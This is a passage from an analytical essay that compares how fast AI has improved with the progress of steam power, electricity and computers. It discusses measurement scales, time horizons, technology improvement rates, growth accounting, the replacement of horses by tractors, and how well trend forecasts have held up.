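| Average duty, Cornwall | 1812–38 | 19 years | 36 | 80 |
| Work per pound of coal, Britain | 1769–1907 | 35 years | 66 | 145 |
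| Power per pound sterling | 1760–1910 | 49 years | 91 | 201 |

Installed horsepower measures diffusion, so it does not belong in a comparison with AI's capability. The other measures all describe how much work people got from a given amount of coal or money, and AI is still 28 to 201 times ahead on them.

The choice of AI measure matters even more, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero and therefore no meaningful doubling time. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which would give a doubling time of 8.6 years. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the index would fit the benchmark results equally well, but the doubling time would be 2.5 years. If it subtracted 120, the doubling time would be 14 months.

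### Ratio scales and interval scales

Duty is a ratio scale, which means it has a true zero: an engine with a duty of zero raises no water. Changing the unit from pounds to kilograms multiplies every figure by the same number *c*, which cancels when one divides a later value by an earlier one:

*cx*₂ / *cx*₁ = *x*₂ / *x*₁

The doubling time is therefore the same in any unit.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but no true zero. Going from 10 to 20°C does not make a room twice as hot, and in Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68. But the rise from 10 to 20°C equals the rise from 20 to 30°C, whichever scale is used. An interval scale can therefore show whether progress is speeding up, but not how long it takes to double. If the size of the steps is also unknown, the numbers give only a ranking.

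A true zero does not guarantee a single answer, either. When a pipe's diameter doubles, its cross-section quadruples, and both quantities have a true zero. In general, if *y* is proportional to *x* to the power *a*, and *x* doubles every *T* years, then

doubling time of *y* = *T* / *a*

A growth rate describes one particular quantity, so someone who cares about a different quantity has to know how the two are related.

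### Does any AI measure have known intervals?

In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI is known to have equal steps. He distinguishes what a test records from what people want to know. It is reasonable to call one runner twice as fast as another if she covers 100 metres in half the time. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would say 50 per cent better.

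Each point on the ECI represents an equal gain in capability only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 50 to 73 per cent takes about as much extra capability as going from 88 to 95. Lewis thinks that using a different shared curve would change the results only slightly. But if each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

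Time horizons seem safer, because minutes have a true zero. Lewis plotted each model's horizon against its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completed. He found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the score, with the horizon doubling for about every 6 percentage points.

This follows from how the tasks are spread out. Suppose their lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from a shortest task *t*₀ to a longest *t*₁, and a model with horizon *h* completes roughly the tasks shorter than *h*. Its score *S* is then about

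*S* = log(*h* / *t*₀) / log(*t*₁ / *t*₀)

Rearranged, this gives

*h* = *t*₀ × (*t*₁ / *t*₀)^*S*

so a steady rise in the score produces exponential growth in the horizon. The numbers roughly fit. At 6 points per doubling, going from 0 to 100 per cent takes about 17 doublings, a 100,000-fold increase, and 100,000 seconds is about 28 hours. METR's longest tasks take up to 30.

A model that improves from completing 40 per cent of the tasks to completing 52 per cent therefore roughly quadruples its horizon. The same passes and failures produce a 12-point rise on a chart of completion rates and a roughly fourfold rise on a chart of horizons, so the same progress can look linear on one and exponential on the other.

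The exponential still has meaning despite the arithmetic, because METR timed people separately from the models. Lewis accepts that the link between human time and AI success is a real finding, but he doubts that it shows exponential growth in ability. Studies of people taking tests suggest that the time someone needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, a steady gain in ability would also let a person take on exponentially longer tasks, and the exponential would come from how human time relates to difficulty.

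He also points out that if minutes were units of capability, the gain of 426 minutes between two consecutive versions, from Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 293 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6 with 719, would be larger than all the earlier progress in AI. The uncertainty in the later figure weakens the example, but any quantity that more than doubles in one step, such as the number of transistors on a chip, grows more in that step than in all the earlier ones combined. The example is a good reason not to call minutes a measure of intelligence, but it is not an objection to measuring the growth of task length itself.

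### What hours and money can measure

The best reply to Lewis is that task length and money are real quantities, whether or not "capability" is one. It makes sense to say that a two-hour job is twice as long as a one-hour job, and because employers pay for labour by the hour, a system that can take on the longer job may well be worth more. Lewis grants much of this and thinks economic measures are the least bad ones available.

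This reply only partly works for task length, because the length depends on who does the task. METR found that its own engineers completed some jobs from its code base about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the baseline times. A constant factor like this would not change the doubling time, but it means that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes this objection and asks in what sense a time horizon could describe what was unusual about James Watt.

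A doubling of task length does not mean a doubling of usefulness either. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025–26, while METR's studies of working programmers first found that AI slowed them down by about 20 per cent and later, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20 per cent. At face value, programmers' speed rose 1.5-fold while the horizon rose fivefold. By the formula above, *a* would be about a quarter, so programmers' speed would double only a quarter as often as the horizon. That would reduce "80 times as fast as steam" to 20 times, though the studies are too uncertain to rely on the exact figure.

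Money works better as a common scale when the result is held fixed. The price of matching an old model's score can be found by checking only which new models score at least as well, so it does not matter if points on the test represent unequal gains in ability. The yearly cost of a horsepower is also the price of a fixed result. However, the price of matching an older model such as GPT-3.5 does not show how much further the best models have advanced.

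Researchers are also trying to build better scales for AI. The *ADELE technical blog* presents a method that rates each test question on 18 kinds of demand, to show which abilities a benchmark actually tests. This could make scores easier to interpret, but rating a question's demands does not give the scale a true zero.

### Comparing machines by what they do

Economists and engineers who study older technologies have also looked for common measures. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) sorted technologies by what they do (store, transport or transform) and what they act on (matter, energy or information). A battery stores energy and a magnetic disk stores information. An engine transforms energy and a calculator transforms information.

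For each function they chose "functional performance metrics", which divide a useful output by something the designer has to economise on, such as weight, volume or cost. One example is an engine's power per kilogram. They collected figures for the best devices of each period, in most cases from the late nineteenth century to about 2005, and fitted an exponential curve to them. The figures for information come from an earlier paper of theirs.

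| Function | Information, growth per year | Energy, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per unit of volume | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Storage per dollar | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| Transport | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| Transport per dollar | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| Transformation | 36.8% | 4.6–5.3% |
| Transformation per dollar | 30.9% | 6.4% |

Information technology improved faster in every row, and did so long before the microchip. The record for information transport begins with the telegraph in the 1850s. Koh and Magee suggest this is because engineers can divide information devices into parts and improve each one separately. Parts that handle a lot of power affect one another through heat and energy losses, so changing one often means redesigning others. Koh and Magee do not claim to have ruled out other explanations, such as differences in demand.

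All of these metrics have a true zero, so their growth rates can legitimately be compared. The method also assumes that devices with the same function are alike enough to share a trend, which holds less well for energy. Between 1884 and 2005, the energy that the best batteries stored per kilogram grew by 2.8 per cent a year. Capacitors, which store electric charge directly, improved by 14.8 per cent a year over a shorter period but still held only about a hundredth as much, so the technology that improves faster can still perform worse. Koh and Magee acknowledge that some of the cost data are poor, especially for power lines.

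Their longest record for steam is of efficiency. Heat engines converted less than 1 per cent of their fuel's energy into work in 1700, and steam turbines converted about 40 per cent in 2000. The fitted growth rate for heat engines is 1.3 per cent a year, which doubles efficiency in a little over 50 years. Efficiency improved unusually fast in the time of Watt and the Cornish engineers.

Koh and Magee's data end before modern AI, but Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar rises by around 30 per cent a year for AI chips, almost the same as the 30.9 per cent Koh and Magee found for all calculating machines since 1890. By this measure, AI has continued a trend more than a century old. But the measure leaves out what is new about AI, which is what the models do with each calculation. If a better training method doubled a model's time horizon on the same chip, calculations per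 dollar would not change.

### Predicting rates from patents

Koh and Magee's method needs decades of performance data, which few technologies have. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate the missing rates from patents. They had measured rates for 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15 per cent of American patents, and looked for something in the patent records that would predict the rates of the others.

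They began by grouping about 5 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The American patent office used two classification systems, and they defined a technology as a set of patents that fall in the same class under both. One example is the 20,437 patents classed under types of internal combustion engine in both systems. After they dropped groups of fewer than 100 patents, 1,757 technologies remained, containing 97 per cent of all the patents.

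Next they calculated each patent's centrality, a measure of how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. Central patents are stepping stones between many earlier and later inventions. Some fields cite more than others, so the researchers compared each patent with its position in 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the network, then ranked it from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year. If *X* is the average for a technology, its predicted yearly improvement *K* is

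*K* = e^(6.217*X* − 4.974) × e^(*σ*²/2)

The second factor is a statistical correction for converting from logarithms. Without it, an average centrality of 0.4 gives 8 per cent a year and an average of 0.5 gives 15 per cent.

Most of the 1,757 technologies improve slowly. The average predicted rate is 19 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent and 83 per cent by less than 25 per cent. Mechanical hair removal is the slowest at 1.9 per cent, and candles improve by 2.8 per cent. Only 201 technologies improve faster than the 36.5 per cent that the researchers use for computer chips. The 20 fastest all involve software, and network management is the fastest at 228.8 per cent.

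These rates, from *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), are predictions because improvement had been measured for very few of the 1,757 technologies. The method assumes that the relation between centrality and improvement in 30 well-documented technologies also holds for the other 1,700 or so. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) found that centrality accounts for 64 per cent of the variation among measured rates, which is good for such indirect evidence but leaves more than a third unexplained.

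The highest rates deserve the most suspicion. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists a similar set of 28 measured technologies, with rates from 3 to 65 per cent a year. A prediction of 228.8 per cent is far above that range and, even as ordinary annual growth, would mean a 150,000-fold improvement in a decade. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* quotes Singh as saying that long-run performance measurements for software have "rarely, if ever, been made", so there is little data to check the prediction against.

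The predictions look high where they can be roughly checked. The predicted rates are 8.8 per cent a year for electric motors and 14 per cent for internal combustion engines, while Koh and Magee measured 2.6 and 4.5 per cent respectively for power per kilogram. The periods and definitions differ, so this does not refute the method, but it is a reason to trust the ranking of technologies more than the rates.

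The patents don't directly help compare AI with steam, because they start long after the age of steam and stop in 2015, before the AI models that people now compare with steam. They do show how fast technologies normally improve, and by that standard even doubling in capability every year or two is exceptional.

### Adjusting prices for quality

Hedonic prices, which adjust for differences in quality, are another way to put progress on one scale. Suppose a computer costs $1,000 and one twice as fast costs $1,500. A year later, the faster computer costs $1,000. A price index that compares the typical $1,000 computer in both years shows no change, while a hedonic index shows that the price of the faster computer fell by a third.

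To do this for a whole market, statisticians fit an equation to the prices *P* of many models, for example

ln *P* = *a* + *b*₁ ln *x*₁ + *b*₂ ln *x*₂ + *ct*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are features such as speed and memory, and *t* is the date in years. The numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how much more buyers paid for better features, and *c* is the yearly change in the price of a machine with the same features. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the price of AI, with a benchmark score as the only feature.

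The method assumes that the listed features are the ones buyers care about, and that market prices reflect how much they care. When these assumptions are wrong, it can miss a lot of progress. For example, computer prices took more than twice as long to halve in the American government's hedonic index as in Nordhaus's.

Hedonic prices also make comparisons with the past uneven, because nobody applied them to the steam engine. Crafts measured steam in horsepower, which he thought was close to what mattered to buyers at the time. But a horsepower from a 1910 engine counts the same as one from a 1760 engine, even though it was steadier. His measure therefore leaves out that improvement, while hedonic prices for computers include every gain in speed.

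Crafts tried to estimate how much this uneven treatment exaggerates the gap between computers and steam. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality while British ones still used traditional methods, and prices fell faster in the American figures, by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and 8.8 points in 1989–94. He calculated that the adjustment added a little under 0.2 points a year to the measured contribution of information technology to American productivity growth. Without it, the figure for 1974–90 would fall from 0.68 points to about 0.5, still more than the 0.38 that steam contributed at its peak.

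### Records, windows and moving tests

Even a sound unit can be used to compare unlike things. METR's trend follows the best AI models, while the 19-year doubling in Cornwall describes the average engine. Comparing the best models with the best engines reduces the ratios from 36 and 80 to 28 and 61. The average engine would be better matched with the average AI system in use, but nobody has measured that system's time horizon.

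The choice of years can matter more than anything else. In Lean's reports, the best engine's duty rose from 45.2 million in 1826 to 76.8 million in 1828, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Over the next ten years it rose only to 84.2 million, a pace at which doubling would take 75 years. AI models released since 2024 improved about 11 times as fast as steam did in 1826–28 and about 300 times as fast as it did in 1828–38. Records of AI are so short that they may cover only a burst of progress like that of 1826–28, so it is hardly fair to compare them with a whole century of another technology.

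Lean could also use the same test throughout, because raising a pound of water by a foot was the same job in 1838 as in 1811. AI researchers have to keep replacing their tests, and they design the new ones to distinguish between the models available at the time. Lewis describes a case in which progress slows but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability. Small improvements would then produce large jumps in score, and an index built from those scores might keep rising steadily unless it assumed the right curve for every test.

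### Which figures can fairly be compared

In the table below, cells that share a letter describe things similar enough to compare, and cells without a letter should not be compared with any others. Letter A marks energy obtained per unit of fuel, B marks the price of a fixed result, C marks a share of a country's or an industry's mechanical power, and D marks a share of American homes.

Only the B column includes all four technologies. In it, the price of AI at a fixed score appears to have halved about four times as fast as the price of computing did, and about 130 times as fast as the price of steam power. But the AI figure covers less than two years, and in one decade the price of computing halved every 11 months. Zhu's estimate for the whole AI market, a halving every 16 months, would put AI about level with computing. The figures for electricity and computing are relative to wages, while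 the one for steam is in the money of the time. Wages rose over that period, so steam would look somewhat faster if its price were also measured relative to wages.

| Technology | Capability doubles every | Price halves every | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 35 years: work per pound of coal, 1769–1907 (A) | 49 years: one horsepower for a year, 1760–1910 (B) | 95 years: British power (C) |
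| Electricity | 25 years or less: electricity per unit of fuel, 1905–55 (A) | 12 years: electricity, first half-century (B) | 43 years: American factory drive (C); 40–45 years: homes with electric light (D) |
| Computers and the internet | 2 years: transistors per chip | 18 months: a computation, 1945–2006 (B) | 31 years: homes with a computer (D); 26 years: homes with internet (D) |
| AI | 89–196 days: time horizon | 4–5 months: a benchmark run at a fixed score, 2024–25 (B) | about 11 years: American adults, if all of them adopt it |

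## Does faster improvement bring faster economic change?

A technology that improves quickly should also spread quickly, because each improvement gives more people a reason to buy it. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) tested this on 18 products that reached more than half of their American market, from the car to the DVD player. Fifteen spread among households, tractors spread among farms, and CT and MRI scanners spread among hospitals.

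For each product they calculated how many percentage points of its market it gained per year, first from launch to 10 per cent, then from 10 to 30 and from 30 to 50. They matched it with the yearly improvement in its main technology, such as the power per kilogram of electric motors for dishwashers, or the number of transistors on a chip for laptops. These rates ranged from 2.8 per cent for tractor engines to 47.5 per cent for MRI. They then fitted this equation:

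ln *S* = *m* + *αN* + *βC* + *γk*

Here *S* is the speed of adoption in one stage and *k* is the rate of improvement. *N* marks products that spread outside households and *C* marks expensive household goods, so *γ* measures the effect of improvement among products with similar buyers and prices. Because the left side is a logarithm, ten extra points of yearly improvement multiply the speed by e^(10*γ*):

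| Stage of adoption | Extra speed per ten points of improvement | The same, allowing for price and type of buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to 10% | 36% | 24% |
| 10% to 30% | 23% | 19% |
| 30% to 50% | 18% | 15% |

The link is strongest at the start. The effects in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance, and the 19 per cent effect above them is borderline. Woo and Magee's explanation is that better performance matters less once most interested buyers have bought.

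Individual products vary widely around this average. Laptops and clothes dryers both took about 19 years to reach 10 per cent of homes, although the microprocessors in laptops improved by 36 per cent a year and the electric motors in dryers by 3 per cent. The test also cannot easily separate the effect of improvement from that of launch date. All five products that run on electric motors came out before 1940, all three that depend on microprocessors came out after 1970, and household technologies have generally spread faster over the decades. The equation does not account for this trend, so some of the effect attributed to improvement may be due to when the products were launched.

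Woo and Magee also tested whether improvement slows as adoption spreads, and found no significant difference between the rate up to 10 per cent adoption and the rate up to 50 per cent. But both periods begin in the same year, so the second includes the first, and comparing them understates any slowdown. Motors improved by 5.5 per cent a year up to 1929 and by 3.5 per cent a year over the whole period to 1966, so they must have improved much more slowly after 1929.

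### How growth accounting works

A product can spread fast and still add little to output. To estimate how much a technology added, economists use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. The equation that Crafts used for steam can be written as

growth of output per worker = *s*₁*c*₁ + *w*₁*a*₁ + *s*₀*c*₀ + *w*₀*a*₀

The first two terms belong to the new technology and the last two to the rest of the economy. *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of the equipment, and *c* is the yearly growth in equipment per worker. *w* is the output of the industry that supplies the technology, as a share of GDP. *a* is that industry's growth in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Crafts measured *a* for steam power by how fast the cost of steam power fell after inflation.

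British railways in 1850–70 are an example of the equation. Their owners received 2.1 per cent of national income, and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year. Multiplying these gives 0.12 percentage points. The industry's output was 4 per cent of GDP and its TFP grew by 3.5 per cent a year, which gives another 0.14 points. Railways therefore added 0.26 points a year to the growth of output per worker.

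In 1830–50 railway capital per worker had grown almost four times as fast, by 22.8 per cent a year, but railways added only 0.16 points because they were still a small part of the economy. According to Crafts, the TFP of American chip-makers grew by 30.9 per cent a year in 1974–90, about nine times as fast as that of the mid-Victorian railways. Chips were only 0.3 per cent of output, so this added at most 0.09 points a year, less than the 0.14 from railway TFP. Even very fast improvement in a technology has little effect on total output until the technology becomes a large part of the economy.

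### Steam, electricity and computers

Adding up stationary engines, railways and steamships gives Crafts's estimates for steam, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

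The often-cited peak of 0.38 points comes from Crafts's 2003 working paper, which left out steamships. He added them in the 2004 published version, and the peak rose to 0.41. Including them also makes the later decline much gentler, because steamships became important only after 1870.

Steam hardly affected British economic growth during the classic period of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770. Steam accounted for 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points of that. Von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower.

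The contributions of electricity and information technology in the United States were larger:

| Technology | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Information technology, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
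| Information technology, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The electricity figures, unlike the others, include Crafts's estimate of spillovers, which are gains to a technology's users that nobody pays its suppliers for. The main spillover came from factory owners redesigning their factories around separate motors. David and Wright had estimated that this added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so the redesign added about 0.7 points to growth in TFP across the economy, most of electricity's contribution in its best decade. Without that gain, electricity's contribution falls to about 0.3 points in the 1920s and a little under 0.4 for 1899–1929, below steam at its peak.

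Steam took about 80 years to deliver its main boost to productivity, by Crafts's estimate, and electricity took about 40. The delay is harder to pin down for computers. Their substantial contribution of 1974–90 came about 30 years after the first electronic machines of the 1940s, and the surge of the late 1990s came about 50 years after them.

The cost of a computation halved more than thirty times as fast as the cost of steam power, but the delay shortened by a factor of less than three, even using the shorter figure for computers. Three technologies with debatable starting dates cannot establish a rule, but in these cases the delay does not appear to have shrunk in proportion to the speed of improvement.

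### What these estimates leave out

These estimates don't include spillovers from steam, though those were probably small before 1850. The main inventions in textiles had come from people working with other sources of power, and canals had already let Birmingham and Manchester grow. Steam's spillovers may have mattered more after 1850. For example, the Corliss engine ran steadily, which made it easier to concentrate production in large plants. Britain got its first one in 1861, so including these gains would make the estimated effect of steam come even later. Spillovers from computers are also missing, and nobody has measured them convincingly.

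Growth accounting also measures how much a technology contributed to growth, not how much growth would have been lost without it. If nobody had built railways, investors would have earned a return on something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued that only the total factor productivity (TFP) part should count as a technology's own contribution.

Steam and early computers made similar contributions to growth if only total factor productivity (TFP) is counted. Steam's TFP contribution was about 0.21 percentage points a year in 1850–70, and information technology's in the United States was 0.27 in 1974–90. Crafts thinks quality-adjusted price indexes added a little less than 0.1 points to the American figure, and without them the two are about level. Crafts's finding that computers mattered more than steam even before the 1990s therefore depends a good deal on also counting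 investment in the technologies. In the late 1990s, however, information technology's TFP contribution alone was 0.77 points.

The equation also treats the income that equipment earns as a measure of what it adds to output, which matters when applying the method to AI. If the owners of AI equipment received 1 per cent of national income and the amount of equipment per worker grew by 50 per cent a year, the method would attribute half a percentage point of annual growth to AI. That is more than steam ever contributed, and the method would not check whether the equipment was doing useful work. This assumption is reasonable when investors have judged the market correctly, but it would have overstated the contribution of the fibre networks that carriers overbuilt in the late 1990s.

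### Two lessons from the same engines

*Big tech transitions are slow*, an essay by Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, treats long delays as normal. Someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, he writes, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. A new machine has to become good enough, then people have to adapt it to one use after another, and then redesign the systems built around the old one. Crawford expects AI to raise growth a great deal, but guesses that the transition will take decades.

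His examples point to two different causes of delay. Electric motors raised output most when owners rearranged their factories, which took time however good the motors were. With steam, nearly all the obstacles he lists were faults in the engine, which faster improvement would have removed sooner. Steam therefore gives less support to the view that reorganisation sets the pace of economic change.

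Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, draws almost the opposite lesson in his essay *Horses* (December 2025). He writes that engines improved steadily for two centuries, by about 20 per cent a decade, and that horses were unaffected for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Steady improvement led to sudden replacement once engines became the better choice, and he expects AI to replace many kinds of human work in the same way.

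The steady rate is about right, since coal use per horsepower-hour improved by about 2 per cent a year. The fall in horse numbers was slower than he says. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives about 19 million horses and mules on American farms in 1930 and just under 8 million in 1950, a fall of about 60 per cent. The decline started earlier and went on longer:

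| Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–40 | 44% | 2.9% |
| 1940–50 | 46% | 6.0% |
| 1950–58 | 57% | 10% |

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor, reports that the number of draft animals on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Forty years later, about an eighth of that number remained. The decline sped up over time, which partly fits Jones's argument, but it still lasted about as long as a person's working life.

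### What replaced the horse, and when

Steam did replace horses quickly in one job, pulling coaches between cities. In early 1830, the year the railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. Yet the total number of horses kept rising, because railways carried far more goods and passengers than coaches had, and horses were needed to take them to and from the station. Railways tended to increase the number and value of horses, according to an American agricultural census of 1860 quoted by Crawford. In England, the number of horses working in transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

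Steam engines also failed on most farms. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* notes that very few farmers ploughed with steam traction engines in 1900, and that US farms still had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910. Those numbers collapsed with the spread of the petrol engine, which was far lighter for its power. The fuel efficiency of steam engines had improved steadily up to 1900, but nobody could have used that record to predict when farms would give up horses, because fuel efficiency was not what kept engines out of the fields.

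In towns, the change was as abrupt as Jones suggests. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, then by another 82 per cent to 380,000 in 1925, as cars and lorries replaced them.

Tractors became good enough for the many different farm jobs one at a time. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first that could, and it could also power the implements it towed. Air-filled rubber tyres, which arrived on new models in 1932, let tractors haul loads on roads and raised their pulling efficiency by up to half in some uses. Within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them.

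Southeast AgNet (2026), citing official figures, reports about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules. The number doubled about every eight years on average. By Woo and Magee's figures, tractors took 25 years from their launch in 1903 to reach 10 per cent of farms, another 16 to reach 30 per cent, and only 7 more to pass half. Their engines improved more slowly than any other technology in the sample, so adoption can speed up without the technology improving faster.

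Horse numbers also make farmers' decisions to switch to tractors look slower than they were. Horses live for many years, so a farmer with healthy ones had reason to keep them even after he would have stopped buying new ones. As tractors spread, the prices of horses and their feed fell, which made keeping them cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the switch to tractors as a problem of replacing old capital, much like the replacement of Newcomen engines after Watt, and conclude that it was far more rapid than historians had thought.

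Tractors still took a long time to affect output. By 1944 they saved about 1.7 billion hours of farm work a year, or 8 per cent of the labour American farms needed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the saving had reached at least 3.4 billion hours by 1960, equal to about a quarter of that year's farm workforce. Half of the gain therefore came more than forty years after the first tractors.

### When improvement stops setting the pace

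Simple arithmetic can reconcile much of this. Suppose each user switches as soon as the new technology's price falls below some level, and the most reluctant user needs a price *R* times lower than the keenest. If the price keeps falling at a steady rate, the time between the first and last switch is

halving time × log₂ *R*

If *R* is 10, the switch takes 3.3 halvings of cost. That would take about 160 years at the rate the cost of steam power fell, and five years at the long-run rate for computation. Jones is right that the same steady progress can produce slow or sudden change, depending on how much users differ. City horses mostly did one kind of work, pulling vehicles on paved streets, so *R* was probably small for them.

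Home computers took about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of American homes, while the formula gives five. Even with the official price index for computers, which halved only every three years, it gives about ten. Price probably held steam back for most of its history, but something slower than falling prices held computers back, such as a lack of useful programs or of people who knew what to do with a computer. If the price of a given level of AI performance halves every four or five months, the formula gives less than a year and a half, and price is even less likely to be the main obstacle.

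### AI's effect on output so far

The evidence of AI's growing capability is strongest in software, so it is a good place to look for the remaining obstacles to economic change. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by 30 per cent.

Writing code is only part of the work of releasing a program. If a share *f* of the work becomes *x* times as fast and the rest stays as it was, total output rises by a factor of

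1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*x*)

A rise of 180 per cent makes *x* equal to 2.8. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if coding was about 36 per cent of the work. If so, an AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, and to review and test it. This calculation is generous because it uses the highest figure for coding and treats more activity as faster work, though some of the extra code may have been worth little. Even so, it shows why further improvement in coding alone could bring smaller and smaller gains.

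METR's studies of individual programmers, which found first a slowdown and later a speed-up, are harder to interpret. A talk on AI Engineer's site discusses one possible explanation for the change, a "J-curve" in which productivity dips while people learn a new tool and then rises. Better models could explain the change equally well. The speakers also discuss the unreliability of developers' reports of their own speed, which is a problem for any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

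In a survey of executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had made no difference to their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three. That would add nearly 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, slightly more than steam did at its peak. But this forecast comes from executives who made little use of AI themselves.

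A rough calculation suggests why Stanford HAI found only mixed evidence for whole economies. Bick and colleagues estimate that Americans used generative AI for 2.0 to 8.1 per cent of their working hours in 2025. If it made workers a fifth more productive during those hours, total output per hour would be 0.4 to 1.6 per cent higher, or 0.1 to 0.5 points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release. The fifth is an assumption, but the resulting range includes the annual gain from steam in its best two decades, and a gain of that size would be easy to miss in national figures. American productivity growth rose by 0.9 points between the early and the late 1990s, and economists still disagreed years later about how much of that was due to computers and how much to the business cycle.

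### Could AI do some of the reorganising?

Crawford's critics object that in all his examples, people had to redesign factories, build better tractors or work out what computers were good for. If AI can do this kind of work, it can help fit itself into a business, and the delay should shrink. Some compare AI to skilled immigrants, who need months to find a place in an economy and do much of the searching themselves. Others distinguish between a tool that workers must learn to use, which may take decades to have its full effect, and a substitute for the worker, which an employer can adopt as soon as it is good enough. For example, a publisher can stop hiring illustrators for decorative lettering once an image generator meets its standard.

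These are analogies and single cases, but there is some better evidence. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the company's use of AI in its own research, so AI can shorten at least one delay, the wait for better AI. That would matter most where faults in the technology itself delay economic change, as they did with steam.

Reorganising a business takes other abilities. Someone has to notice that a procedure no longer makes sense, persuade the people who run it to change it, and take responsibility if the new one fails. This takes judgement, and METR found models weaker at judgement than at coding. Crawford himself cites Dario Amodei, who expects physical limits, missing data and social constraints to slow even very capable AI.

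AI could therefore shorten the delay, and in software it may already be doing so, but nobody has yet shown this for the economy as a whole. Software companies should provide the first good test, because their work is already on computers and they need few new buildings or machines. Releases are still far behind coding activity in the figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, but they should begin to catch up if AI takes over much of the reviewing, testing and planning.

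## How well have past curves predicted what came next?

In 1798 an engine at Herland in Cornwall reached a duty of 27 million, probably the highest anyone had achieved. James Watt inspected it, had many experiments run on it, and pronounced it perfect, and he thought nobody should expect further improvement. Forty years later the best Cornish engine reached 84.2 million, more than three times as much.

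Extending the trend would have given a better forecast than Watt's, though still a poor one. His first full-size engines had reached 21.6 million in 1776, so the best duty had risen by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate it would have been about 40 million in 1838, less than half the actual figure. A forecaster in 1838 could easily have predicted too much growth instead. If average duty had kept growing as it had since 1812, it would have reached almost 100 million by 1858, but it peaked in the early 1840s and then fell.

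### Testing forecasts on old data

To find out how reliable such forecasts are in general, researchers use hindcasting. They pretend to be at some date in the past, fit a curve to the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. They mainly wanted to compare two rules:

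Moore's law: cost = *B*e^(−*mt*)

Wright's law: cost = *Bx*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time and *x* is the total number of units ever produced. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of what anyone does. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, perhaps because makers learn from experience.

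Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the rule. A formula that combined the two rules fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison.

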